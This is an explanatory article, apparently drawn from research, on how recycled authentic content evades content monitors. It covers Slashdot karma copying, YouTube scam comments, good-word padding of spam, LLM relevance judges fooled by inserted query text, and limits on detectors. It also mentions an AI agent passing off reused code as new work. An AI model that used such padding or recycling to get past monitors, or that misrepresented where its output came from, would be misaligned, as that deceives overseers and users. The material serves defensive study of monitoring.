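# Recycled legitimate content as a way to evade AI content monitors

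## Content monitors and the reuse of authentic material

A content monitor is an automated system, often a language model, that accepts, ranks or flags an item by examining the item itself. Forums use them to catch spam, and software companies use them to check code before it enters a product. Recycled content is authentic material that someone reuses while hiding its origin or misstating its context. It is hard to defend against because the recycled item often merits the score the monitor gives it.

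On a forum where members vote on each other's comments, an account can gain reputation from someone else's work by reposting an old comment that readers liked. For example, it might paste a two-year-old explanation of why home routers drop connections, word for word, under a new story about routers. The monitor would correctly score the copy as on topic and well written. Most readers wouldn't remember the original, so they would vote the copy up in good faith. On many sites, reputation also affects how prominently an author's next comment appears. In *The Copied Item Injection Attack*, Oostendorp and Sami found people doing much the same on the technology news site Slashdot.

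### What a monitor takes in and puts out

Email filters are the oldest familiar example. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, set out one that worked on single words. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones and, from the word counts in each pile, estimated for every word the probability that a message containing it was spam. For a new message the filter picked the fifteen words whose probabilities lay furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them:

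P(spam) = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

Graham's spam filter calculates the probability that a message is spam from its text and headers, and treats anything above 0.9 as spam. Two words with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, with no other evidence, give a combined probability of 0.9997.

Trained classifiers replace a table of words with a model fitted to thousands of labeled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier never receives the rules that the human labelers applied, so it has to infer them from what the labeled items have in common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that takes a written policy along with the item to be judged, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A review site could write a policy on fake-looking reviews and apply it the same day, without retraining the model. This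 method is slow and expensive to run across a whole platform, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it.

Large platforms are moving toward language models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that in a test, the models outperformed its existing automation and human reviewers at spotting fake celebrity accounts. Meta had begun deploying more advanced systems by the time of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

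AI monitors review code in a similar way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) at OpenAI and does much better when given the whole repository than when given only the change. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its own reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure doesn't measure how much the reviewer missed, which is probably more important for recycled content.

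Two of a monitor's estimates matter here, however it produces them. A relevance score estimates how well an item fits the topic, query or task, and a quality score estimates how good the item is, regardless of who made it. Some monitors report the two separately, and others combine them into one verdict. Recycled content exploits the quality score, because an accurate score is the same whether the item comes from its author or from someone who copied it.

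### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false positive is a legitimate item that a monitor flags, and a false negative is a bad item that it passes. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the monitor flags. Even when this rate is small, most flags can be wrong if the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are bad, is also low.

Suppose 10,000 comments arrive in a day and 100 of them (1%) are recycled. A detector catches 90 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198 comments. About 31% of its 288 flags are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 comments (0.1%) are recycled, the same detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 200 others, so more than 95% of its flags are mistakes.

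Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram, but that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Someone who sees only the first figure will think better of the system than someone whose post was wrongly removed. Low base rates are normal in content moderation. For example, Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025.

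Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which measured AI-written text on Reddit, used a threshold of 0.99 and included only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its flags are trustworthy as a result, but its count leaves out every short comment. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Graham judged that, for most people, losing a legitimate email is ten times as bad as receiving a spam email.

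No quality threshold helps with the router comment. Passing the copy is correct if the monitor's task is to find comments that are off topic or badly written, but it is a false negative if the task is to find comments under a false author's name. Raising the threshold would make matters worse, because weaker but honest comments would fail before the copy did.

### Four kinds of recycled content

The router comment is a whole copy, meaning the entire item is reused unchanged under a new name. The equivalent on video platforms is the re-upload. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) lists re-uploads among the practices that reduce a post's reach. It also lists what amounts to a second kind of copy, the altered copy, which keeps the substance of the original but changes its surface. Meta's examples are adding a border, inserting captions and changing the speed of a clip. In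 text, the change might be punctuation, a few synonyms or a translation. Such edits add little for a human viewer, but they can defeat a system that looks for exact matches.

Padding is legitimate material that a sender adds to a harmful item to improve its overall score. Graham came across an advertisement that got past the filter because it happened to contain words from Graham's real correspondence, among them "perl", "python" and the name of a friend, each with a spam probability of 0.01. The message also contained "guarantee" at 0.98 and "prices" at 0.94. The formula above gives its fifteen words a combined spam probability below one in a trillion. The filter had counted the incriminating words, but the innocent ones outweighed them. Graham noted that the filter would probably have caught the same message if the recipient hadn't worked with programming languages, so padding of this sort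 has to suit its target.

The remaining kind is an authentic item in a false context. The item may be unaltered, but the account that accompanies it is false. For example, someone posts a ten-year-old photograph of a flood under a headline about today's storm, or attaches last month's genuine test results to this month's version of a program. Inspecting the photograph more closely won't necessarily reveal the deception, because the photograph is genuine.

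These kinds combine easily. A sender can alter a copy and then use it as padding.

### Reuse that deceives nobody

Most repetition on the internet is innocent, and any detector of reuse will encounter it constantly. Writers quote other people's words and credit them. Protesters sometimes use repetition itself as their message by posting one text over and over, as Oostendorp and Sami found with a banned piece of decryption code. Through syndication, many newspapers print the same news agency story, by agreement and under the agency's name. In each case, the text is copied exactly and nobody is misled about its source.

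A rule against copying is hardest to apply to software, because programmers routinely reuse code and are expected to. Open-source licenses permit this, usually on the condition that the copyright notice stays with the code. A contributor who includes a licensed library with its notice intact is not recycling content in the sense used here. If the contributor removes the notice and presents the library as original work, the code is the same but the contributor has misrepresented its origin.

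Templates are text that people expect to be the same, such as a contract clause or the headings of a bug report. They become suspect because of how someone uses them. YouTube's *Spam Policy* targets repetitive or templated content meant to inflate engagement artificially, so a violation depends on purpose as much as wording.

AI-written imitation also differs from recycled content in that there may be no earlier item to find. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* covers a company that promotes products through AI-written replies on Reddit and claimed in its pitch that many of them would collect upvotes. Readers can be just as deceived about who is talking to them, but a search of old comments would probably find no match. The objections also differ. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen Reddit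 moderators in 2023, one of whom objected to AI answers even when they were accurate, because the forum existed for people to explain things in their own words. The distinction between copying and imitation is less clear when a model rewrites a particular post. It makes sense to call the result an altered copy if the substance of an identifiable original survives, and an imitation if the model has only picked up a general style.

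Platforms use different definitions for their own purposes. Meta's category of "unoriginal" content is broader than recycled content, since Meta also demotes videos in which someone merely watches along with another person's clip, although such videos may hide nothing about their source.

### Where the harm lies, and who causes it

In some submissions, the harm is in one part of the content, the payload, which might be a link to a fraudulent shop or a few lines of malicious code surrounded by authentic material. Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would eventually force spammers to cut their messages to a bland sentence and a web address. Such a message still contains a payload for a monitor to find.

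The router comment contains nothing harmful in itself, but it earns the account an undeserved reputation that its operator can later use for something else. Reddit users call this karma farming, after the site's reputation points. A moderator of Reddit's large news forum told Lloyd and colleagues about an operation that built up accounts by automated commenting and then used them to try to sway a narrative. On sites that pay by audience size, the gain is money. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that Meta had acted against 500,000 accounts for spammy behavior or fake engagement. Under Meta's current rules, an account that keeps posting mainly unoriginal material can lose both recommendations and payment.

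Recycled work can also serve as false evidence of ability. If a student submits someone else's essay, the teacher's grade may be fair for the essay but worthless as a measure of the student's ability. Sometimes the person harmed is the reader, who sees an old flood photograph and believes that a particular street is under water today.

Spammers rely on volume because few people respond. By Graham's figures, spam drew at best 15 responses per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalog, but it paid because sending cost almost nothing. According to *The History of Digital Spam* (2019), people ran most spam operations by hand up to the early 2000s; bots then made it cheap to hold personalized exchanges at scale. Language models can now write a new comment for almost nothing, so saving effort is a weaker reason to copy old ones than it was. A stronger reason is that an old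 comment with hundreds of votes has already proved popular with much the same audience.

A plagiarist may reuse content only once, under a real name and with an otherwise honest record, so a defender has little behavior to study. A malicious code contributor who wants a project to accept a harmful change can hide it in legitimate code, or first build trust with sound contributions. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, might be told to write a function and instead submit one from a public library, or an answer left over from an earlier task, without saying where it came from. This counts as recycled content even if nobody intended to deceive, because the definition depends on how the item is presented, and a user who asked for new work will wrongly believe they got it.

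### Four questions a defender can ask

Is it good? Is it new? Where did it come from? Who sent it, and how do they behave?

Content monitors assess whether an item is good, not whether it is new, so the router comment passes. Copy detection looks for reuse by comparing an item with a collection of earlier ones. It would catch the router comment if the forum kept its archive and searched it. It is less useful for the flood photograph, since a match shows that the picture is old only if the earlier copy has a reliable date.

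Provenance is a record of where an item came from and what has happened to it since. In some systems, the record includes a signature that reveals tampering. A camera or a build server can produce such a record, but pasting text into a comment box normally doesn't, so a missing record there is no reason for suspicion.

Evidence about the sender can help a monitor when the item itself is uninformative. Attribution connects an item to the person, account or system responsible for it, and behavioral context is evidence from what that sender does across many items and over time. Working systems already combine such evidence with content scores. In *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*, lyra (2026) published removal notices that Reddit had exposed by mistake in 2021. One notice lists a comment's spam score of about 0.73 alongside an account age of less than an hour and a half, karma of −1,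 four user reports, the internet provider and the email domain. The stated reason for removal was "potential spam content from unproved user", which refers to both the text and the account. The notice gives no weights, so an outsider can't tell how much each factor counted. An account that had built up karma by reposting popular content would have looked better on that list than an honest new user's account.

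## Relevance and quality: what a copied item gains

Oostendorp and Sami looked for copied comments on Slashdot, where each comment had a score from −1 to 5 and readers could hide low-scoring ones. Members rated each other's comments, and good ratings added to the author's karma. Members with more karma were more likely to get the right to rate others, and their new comments started with a higher score. In 2007 a web comic about gaining karma on Slashdot jokingly advised members to find an old top-rated post on the same topic and post it again. Old posts often fitted because the same topics kept returning. Slashdot had run more than 200 stories on Windows Vista alone.

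### How a rating becomes a reputation

Oostendorp and Sami describe the scheme with a small model. Each item i has content, a named creator and a recommendation level rec(i), which is how prominently the site shows it. Each user u has a reputation R(u). They assume that rec(i) depends on the item's ratings and its creator's reputation, and that R(u) rises when one of u's items does well. They also assume that two items with the same content tend to get similar ratings, because raters can't reliably tell which is the copy.

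Suppose a copier, a, finds an item with a high recommendation level and posts the same content as a new item, c. Raters like it, so rec(c) rises, and R(a) rises with it. Later a posts t, the item that a wants people to see. The copier's gain is the difference between rec(t) and what it would have been without the copy, regardless of whether a could have written c.

Paying people to rate truthfully doesn't help, because the raters are already honest. Tools that look for accounts with strange rating patterns don't help either, because the copier doesn't have to rate anything.

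### What 735 copied comments earned

The study used a snapshot of Slashdot from January 2009, with 20,830,313 comments by 307,158 users. A search for long stretches of identical text turned up 196,349 pairs of comments, many of them innocent. Oostendorp and Sami then discarded every pair that had another plausible explanation. They kept a pair only if it met six conditions:

- The original had a rating of 4 or 5, so there was a reason to copy it.
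- The shared text made up at least 90% of the copy.
- The copy began with the shared text, since people usually introduce a quotation.
- The two comments appeared under different stories.
- The copier was logged in, because an anonymous user gains no karma.
- The original had only one copy, which rules out protesters and habitual reposters.

This left 735 pairs from 423 users. The researchers read about two dozen of the pairs and saw no other apparent reason for the duplication. That is about one comment in 28,000, and the true number is probably higher because the conditions are strict.

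The copies had a mean rating of 2.15, against 1.16 for all comments on the site, and 30.4% of them reached 4 or 5, against 6.2% overall. This comparison slightly favors the copies because only the site-wide figures include anonymous comments. The copies rated 0.73 points higher than the same user's average, which is a fairer comparison. Part of that gap may still be due to position, since about 78% of the copies started a new thread, compared with 30% of all comments, and raters may treat such comments differently.

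Copying was far from a sure thing. Every original had scored at least 4, yet about seven in ten copies didn't.

Oostendorp and Sami also checked whether the copiers were otherwise good contributors. In the 683 cases where the original had a named author, the copiers' other comments had an average score of 1.38, compared with 1.70 for the original authors' other comments. The likely reason is that the copied comments reflected the ability of the original authors, who were better commenters than the copiers. Karma may also explain part of the gap, because an author with more of it starts each comment at a higher score. The copiers weren't terrible contributors, but readers who judged them by the copied comments would have expected too much.

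### Scam accounts in YouTube comments

A comment copied from an old story has to suit the new one. A reply written for one conversation rarely makes sense in another, which is probably why so many of the Slashdot copies started threads. *Evolving Bots* (Na, Cho and Shin, 2023) studied YouTube accounts that copied or reworded popular comments from under the same video. This made it easier to be relevant.

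These comments contained no link or sales pitch. Viewers who opened the account's profile page would find a link to a scam, usually a fake dating service or an offer of free game currency. A monitor that examined only the comment would have found it relevant and harmless.

In August 2022 the researchers collected 22.5 million comments from 45,322 recent videos by creators on a list of the top 1,000 YouTubers in the United States. About 12.5 million accounts had written the comments, too many to inspect one by one, so the researchers narrowed the search to comments that resembled others. They trained a language model on YouTube comments and used it to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby comments, and every comment in a group became a candidate.

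The candidates included the legitimate original comments and comments from people who had independently had the same thought. On a hand-labeled sample, this step caught about 82% of the suspicious comments, but about 36% of the comments it picked out were innocent, so similarity alone would have been a poor reason to ban anyone.

To confirm which candidates were scam accounts, the researchers visited their profile pages and collected the links. The candidates made up 2.46% of all commenters. After excluding well-known websites and domains that appeared only once, the researchers checked the remaining 74 domains in fraud databases and similar services, which confirmed 72 as scams. The 1,134 accounts that linked to these scam domains had commented on 31.73% of the videos. Na and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the clustering step misses some accounts. However, the videos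 came from very popular channels, and the study found that scam accounts favored creators with more subscribers, so the share of videos affected across all of YouTube could well be lower.

The copies averaged 27 likes, against 707 for the original comments. Even so, the copy appeared above the original in 21.2% of cases, and in 8.2% it was among the first 20 comments that YouTube loads. Visibility matters more to a scam account than likes. Replies seem to have helped as well as good content. In one campaign, 60 of the 63 accounts replied to one another's comments, and that campaign had the highest rate of comments in the first 20.

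Over six months of monitoring, YouTube removed about 48% of the accounts. The researchers estimated how many people each account had exposed to its scam by combining video views with how often the creator's audience interacts. They estimated that the average surviving account had exposed more people than the average banned one.

### Does a good repost harm anyone?

Oostendorp and Sami take seriously the objection that a reposted comment does readers no harm if it is good. The high ratings suggest that readers valued the copies, and many had presumably never seen the originals. Someone whose router keeps dropping its connection gets the same help from an explanation no matter who posts it.

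But the copier could have given readers all of that by quoting the old comment and naming its author, which takes almost no extra work and was common on Slashdot. So the benefit of reposting doesn't justify hiding the source. Oostendorp and Sami point out that leaving out the credit suggests the copier expected better ratings without it.

Hiding the source does have drawbacks. Karma becomes a worse guide to who is worth reading, and a reader who asks a follow-up question is asking someone who didn't write the explanation and may not understand it. Oostendorp and Sami expect copiers to ignore such questions, though they didn't measure this.

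The Slashdot evidence suggests that these harms were small. A few hundred copies among 20.8 million comments can't have distorted the ratings much, and the gap between copiers and original authors was only about a third of a point. The harm would grow if many people copied comments. The reply doesn't hold for YouTube, where the harmless comment led viewers to a scam.

### Padding a spam email

The YouTube accounts kept the lure out of their comments, but an email spammer usually has to put the payload in the message and can only try to outweigh it with legitimate text.

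Graham's filter multiplied word probabilities together. A naive Bayes filter, the standard version of the same idea, is easier to follow as a sum. It is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. If we count only the words that are present, the score of a message is:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over all words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is. Each later term is the weight of one word, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message whose score exceeds a threshold.

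Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero, and take logarithms to base 2. The words in a short advertisement might have these weights:

| Word | Where it is more common | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| guarantee | 8 times as common in spam | +3 |
| prices | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| offer | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
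| Tuesday | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |

A message with only the first three words scores 7, so a filter with a threshold of 4 blocks it. If the sender adds the last two words, the score falls to 3 and the message gets through, even though the advertisement is just as bad.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well adding words typical of legitimate mail got spam past filters, using real mail from 2004. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but sets them differently, on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail users. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. If the spammer could send test messages and see whether they were blocked, 30 words or fewer were enough.

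Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. The words that helped a message get past the filter were common in legitimate mail and rare in spam.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to defeat for a spammer who could test messages. Nine well-chosen words were enough to get half of the blocked spam through, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter's accuracy on ordinary mail came with a few very large weights, which a spammer could find and use.

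Retraining the filters on padded messages restored roughly their original accuracy. But Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same word lists, so the result depends on the defender retraining faster than spammers find new words.

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noted that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say that padding spam worked, while those behind Bayesian filters said it didn't. After reviewing the published tests, he concluded that the problem was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", provided that spammers got no feedback and filters were retrained regularly.

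Most of these experiments added individual words. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes an earlier test by Webb and colleagues that came closer to recycling content by mixing spam with portions of legitimate messages. The accuracy of four filters, which had been as high as 98% on normal mail, fell to between 50% and 75%.

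### Scoring the parts separately

The defense Jorgensen and colleagues propose prevents legitimate words from offsetting spam words. It divides a message into parts, scores each one, and treats the whole message as spam if any part looks like spam. In the toy example, "guarantee", "prices" and "offer" would fall into one part, which would still score 7 no matter how often the sender mentioned meetings.

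They tested the method on 36,674 emails in date order, training on one batch and testing on the next. In the test batches, they padded half of the spam with up to 500 legitimate-looking words. They set each filter so that nine in ten of its flags were correct, then measured recall, the share of spam it caught. Recall fell from 98.6% to 56.7% for an ordinary logistic regression filter, which scores the message as a whole, but only from 96.3% to 92.7% for the filter that grouped words by how spammy they were.

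How the message is divided strongly affects recall. Cutting each email in half by position lowered it from 97.2% to 67.3%, probably because a large enough block of legitimate words can outweigh the spam in both halves.

The defense slightly reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking, as the starting figures show. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried ignoring innocent words altogether. Padding then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam, because innocent words are evidence that a message is legitimate.

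They also tried an extreme case where the spammer knew every legitimate-looking word the filter used and added all of them to every spam message. The grouped filter still caught 74.3% of the spam, compared with 5.7% for ordinary logistic regression, but more of its flags were wrong. The researchers considered every filter they tested effectively defeated.

Scoring the parts of a message separately works only if some part is bad, so it doesn't catch the copied router comment, in which every sentence is as good as the whole.

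### Language models as judges

Early tests showed that a few well-chosen words can mislead some language models, even though they can read a sentence in context. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, gave nine models passages of random words with a search query inserted in the middle. Given the simplest instructions, GPT-4 labeled about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o, a newer model, was much more resistant. Several of the models that failed had agreed with human assessors about as well as humans agree with each other, so a good average score had hidden the weakness, much as it had for the maximum entropy spam filter.

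Small models still overrated relevance in 2026. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages that human assessors had already labeled. When the models had to choose between relevant and not relevant, they rated 19% to 45% of passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low. The models were over 95% confident whether they were right or wrong, so their stated probabilities didn't help identify the mistakes.

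Yu and colleagues added a sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. When the sentence only repeated the query, Google's Gemma gave most of the passages the top mark, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. The models rarely gave the top mark when the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, so matching the query's words could raise a passage's mark more than answering it.

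The same mistake also occurs in practical work. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a model that screened papers for a review and included one about managing type 1 diabetes solely because the abstract mentioned open-source software. This kind of error favors recycled content, since an authentic text on a related subject often contains the right vocabulary.

Crude padding doesn't always work on a language model. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), duplicating a response lowered its score from an automated grading system by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding certain stock phrases raised the score, but by a smaller amount.

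Familiar text may also have an advantage. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families make 9,312 judgments between pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. On average, an answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from judges in other families, and the effect remained after the researchers used human ratings to control for quality.

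One possible reason is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. Each word or piece of a word in a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that predictability causes the effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own work among the most predictable answers, clearly on a coding test but barely on a health test.

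If predictable text does get a bonus, a much-copied passage might get one too, because it probably appeared many times in the model's training data. These studies don't test that directly, because they compared AI-written answers. In a closer test, Moëll (2026, *What is Good?*) had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, from famous novels to anonymous forum posts, and its reasoning named the source of six. Over five runs, the openings of five famous novels averaged 9.3 out of 10, and imitations in the same styles on new subjects averaged 7.8. As Moëll notes, the imitations were also worse writing, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from recognition.

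The model immediately identified a passage by George Orwell and went on to praise it. That was reasonable, since the task was to rate the writing and nobody had claimed to be its author. But a monitor with the same instructions might also praise a plagiarized submission, even if it identified the source.

Human experts can make a similar mistake. In one study, experts scored an AI-written research proposal for novelty and feasibility without noticing that it was plagiarized. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) later reexamined the proposal with a new group of experts who had been told to look for possible sources. They found the original paper, and its authors confirmed the match.

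## Why content alone may not reveal reuse

The experts who caught the plagiarized research proposal looked beyond the proposal itself for possible sources. Checking for sources matters because a copy can be identical to the original, in which case even careful reading cannot tell them apart.

### Identical items get identical scores

The argument has four steps:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on the item.
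2. The recycled item is identical to a legitimate one.
3. Identical inputs get identical scores.
4. So no threshold separates the recycled item from the legitimate one.

If a monitor gives the original router comment a score of 0.9, it must give the word-for-word copy the same score. A threshold of 0.8 lets both through, and a threshold of 0.95 blocks both. Some monitors are partly random and might score the same text differently on two runs, but the copy is still exactly as likely to pass as the original. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the two texts would still be identical. So would a filter that screens an AI agent's stored notes for false memories, if a false note reads just like a true one.

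The conclusion is only that a monitor can't accept the original and reject the copy based on the text alone. The text may still be useful evidence, since some texts are more likely than others to be copies. A monitor could flag every text that is likely to be a copy, but it would also flag the people who wrote such texts honestly. Reuse may still be detectable, because a defender may have evidence besides the text.

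### What the text adds to the odds

A statistical version of the argument separates the evidence in the text from all the other evidence. Let x be the item and c its context, such as the account that posted it and where it appeared. By Bayes' rule:

P(recycled | x, c) / P(original | x, c) = [P(recycled) / P(original)] × [P(x | recycled) / P(x | original)] × [P(c | x, recycled) / P(c | x, original)]

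The odds of reuse are the prior odds times a content ratio times a context ratio. The prior odds reflect how common reuse is. The content ratio is how much more likely this text is to appear among recycled items than among original ones, and the context ratio is the same comparison for the circumstances. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If copiers posted the same texts as honest members, in the same proportions, the content ratio would be 1 for every item and only context could change the odds.

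*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) encountered this problem when trying to trace the spread of documents produced by Poison Fountain, a tool that mixes fabricated details with real code and text. The study looked for distinctive strings in 2,000 of these documents. Each confirmed fabrication appeared only once, so there was no recurring mark to search for elsewhere. The strings that did recur were real material the tool had reused from its sources, such as function names and license notices. Finding one of those elsewhere would not have shown that the text came from Poison Fountain, because ordinary code and text contain them too.

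### A ceiling on the best possible detector

Content ratios usually differ from 1 for at least some items. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two sources are overall:

TV = ½ × the sum over all possible items of |P(item | recycled) − P(item | original)|

It is 0 if the sources produce the same items equally often, and 1 if no item could come from both. As a small example, suppose a monitor can only tell what kind of comment it is looking at:

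| Kind of comment | Share of originals | Share of recycled comments |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 50% | 40% |
| Question | 30% | 30% |
| Explanation | 20% | 30% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is half of 0.2, or 0.1. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if the two sources are equally common, the smallest possible error rate for a detector given the exact values in both columns is (1 − TV)/2. That is 45% here, compared with 50% for guessing.

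Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of recycled items the detector flags) against the false positive rate (the share of originals it flags) at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen recycled item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

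Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit for any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof was written for AI-written and human text, but it works for any two sources, including recycled and original comments. A detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. The ROC curve therefore can't rise above a line that starts at height TV on the left and reaches the top where the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area above this line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square shows that the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula.

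With TV = 0, the limit is 0.5, so the best detector is no better than a coin toss. With TV = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. The best detector for the table above would score slightly lower, at 0.565. Sadasivan and colleagues constructed pairs of sources for which a detector reaches the limit exactly, so no formula based on TV alone could give a tighter limit.

AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice, so the limit on the true positive rate is often more informative. If TV is 0.1 and the defender accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 11% of recycled items. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

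Measuring TV for real writing is very hard because there are so many possible texts. To estimate it, Sadasivan and colleagues had to sort the whole vocabulary into five groups and compare sequences of groups. The formula is therefore more useful for reasoning about detectors than for grading them. *Watermarking* (2026) treats the bound as a reason to report which distributions and transformations a detector's test covered.

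### Where the premises fail

The assumption that a verdict depends only on the item is false when a monitor keeps a record of earlier items. According to Oostendorp and Sami, Slashdot began logging a fingerprint of every comment in March 2001 and rejected exact repeats. A copy was rejected after the original had been accepted because the original's fingerprint was by then in the log. Two people almost never write the same 200 words independently, so the content ratio of an exact copy is very large for a defender who has the original on file, but it may be close to 1 for a defender who has never seen the original.

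A language model's memory of its training data helps less. Recognizing a text can show that it is old, but to conclude that the sender didn't write it, the monitor also needs to know who the sender is. DeepSeek R1 recognized the Orwell passage in Moëll's test, and it would have recognized the passage just as well if Orwell had sent it in.

The premise that the items are identical holds for whole copies and for authentic items in a false context. It doesn't hold for padded items or for authentic items altered to do harm, because both contain a payload. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, found that such alterations can leave obvious traces. Other researchers had created false news articles by swapping the names of people and places, to test systems that compare an article with its photograph. Luo and colleagues trained a model on the names alone. On one version of the test,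 it picked the real article out of two 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the original system, which also saw the photographs. On another version, it beat the original system by 96% to 76%.

Some alterations leave no useful trace. If someone changes a few words of the router comment to hide its source, the change adds nothing harmful, and the new wording may be as natural as the old.

Even exact copies can differ from originals as a group, because copiers choose what to copy. Someone who wants karma has no reason to repost a dull comment, so an unusually good comment is somewhat more likely to be a copy. In theory, this selection can make the two groups very different. If copiers posted only comments from the best 6% and originals covered the whole range, the total variation distance (TV) between the groups would be about 0.94.

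A forum could hardly detect copies if its only clue were that a comment is good. On Slashdot, about 220 of the identified copies had a score of 4 or 5, out of 1.3 million comments with those scores. Treating every such comment as suspect would have produced about 5,800 flags for each copy found, nearly all of them against the site's better contributors. The study can't show how strongly copiers prefer good comments, because Oostendorp and Sami kept only copies of originals that had scored 4 or 5.

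AI-text detectors have made a similar mistake. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by people writing English as a second language. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, partly because the essays used predictable wording, which is also common in AI text. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, even though they now did contain AI writing. AI text does tend to be more predictable than human text, but many honest writers also use predictable wording.

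### What the surroundings add

The same item can mean different things in different places. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of baked goods, which may be harmless in one setting and an advertisement for illicit drugs in another.

Luo and colleagues built a large test of this kind from real news photographs and captions. Each caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a real but unrelated one that looks plausible. As in the four-step argument, any monitor that sees only the caption must give both cases the same answer, so it is right exactly half of the time.

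A model that saw only the photographs did little better, scoring 53% on the mixed version of the test. The same type of model scored 60% when given both photograph and caption, and 66% with more training data. Current models may well do better, but a caption-only model would still score 50%.

People also found the test hard. Luo and colleagues showed each of 200 pairs to five workers and told them not to use a search engine. The workers accepted 96% of the genuine pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones. They were right 76% of the time when they felt no need to search, and 59% when they thought a search would have helped. The caption provides some of the context missing from the photograph, but often not enough for people to recognize a false pair.

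On Slashdot, one piece of context is whether a comment starts a thread. Of the identified copies, 573 did, or 78.0%, compared with 6.28 million of the site's 20.8 million comments, or 30.2%. Ignoring the text, this gives a context ratio of:

0.780 / 0.302 ≈ 2.6

Starting a thread multiplies the odds that a comment is an identified copy by about 2.6, but only from about 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 11,000 (573 of 6.28 million thread-starters). For comments that don't start a thread, the odds fall to about 1 in 90,000.

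The count of copies is a conservative minimum. If there were ten times as many, and the same share of them started threads, about one thread-starter in 1,100 would be a copy, which is still far too few to justify action against anyone. Starting from the original count, a defender would need about eleven independent clues of this strength to reach even odds of having found a copy. Clues are rarely independent, so in practice it would take more. One strong clue, such as a match in the archive, is much better evidence than a collection of weak ones.

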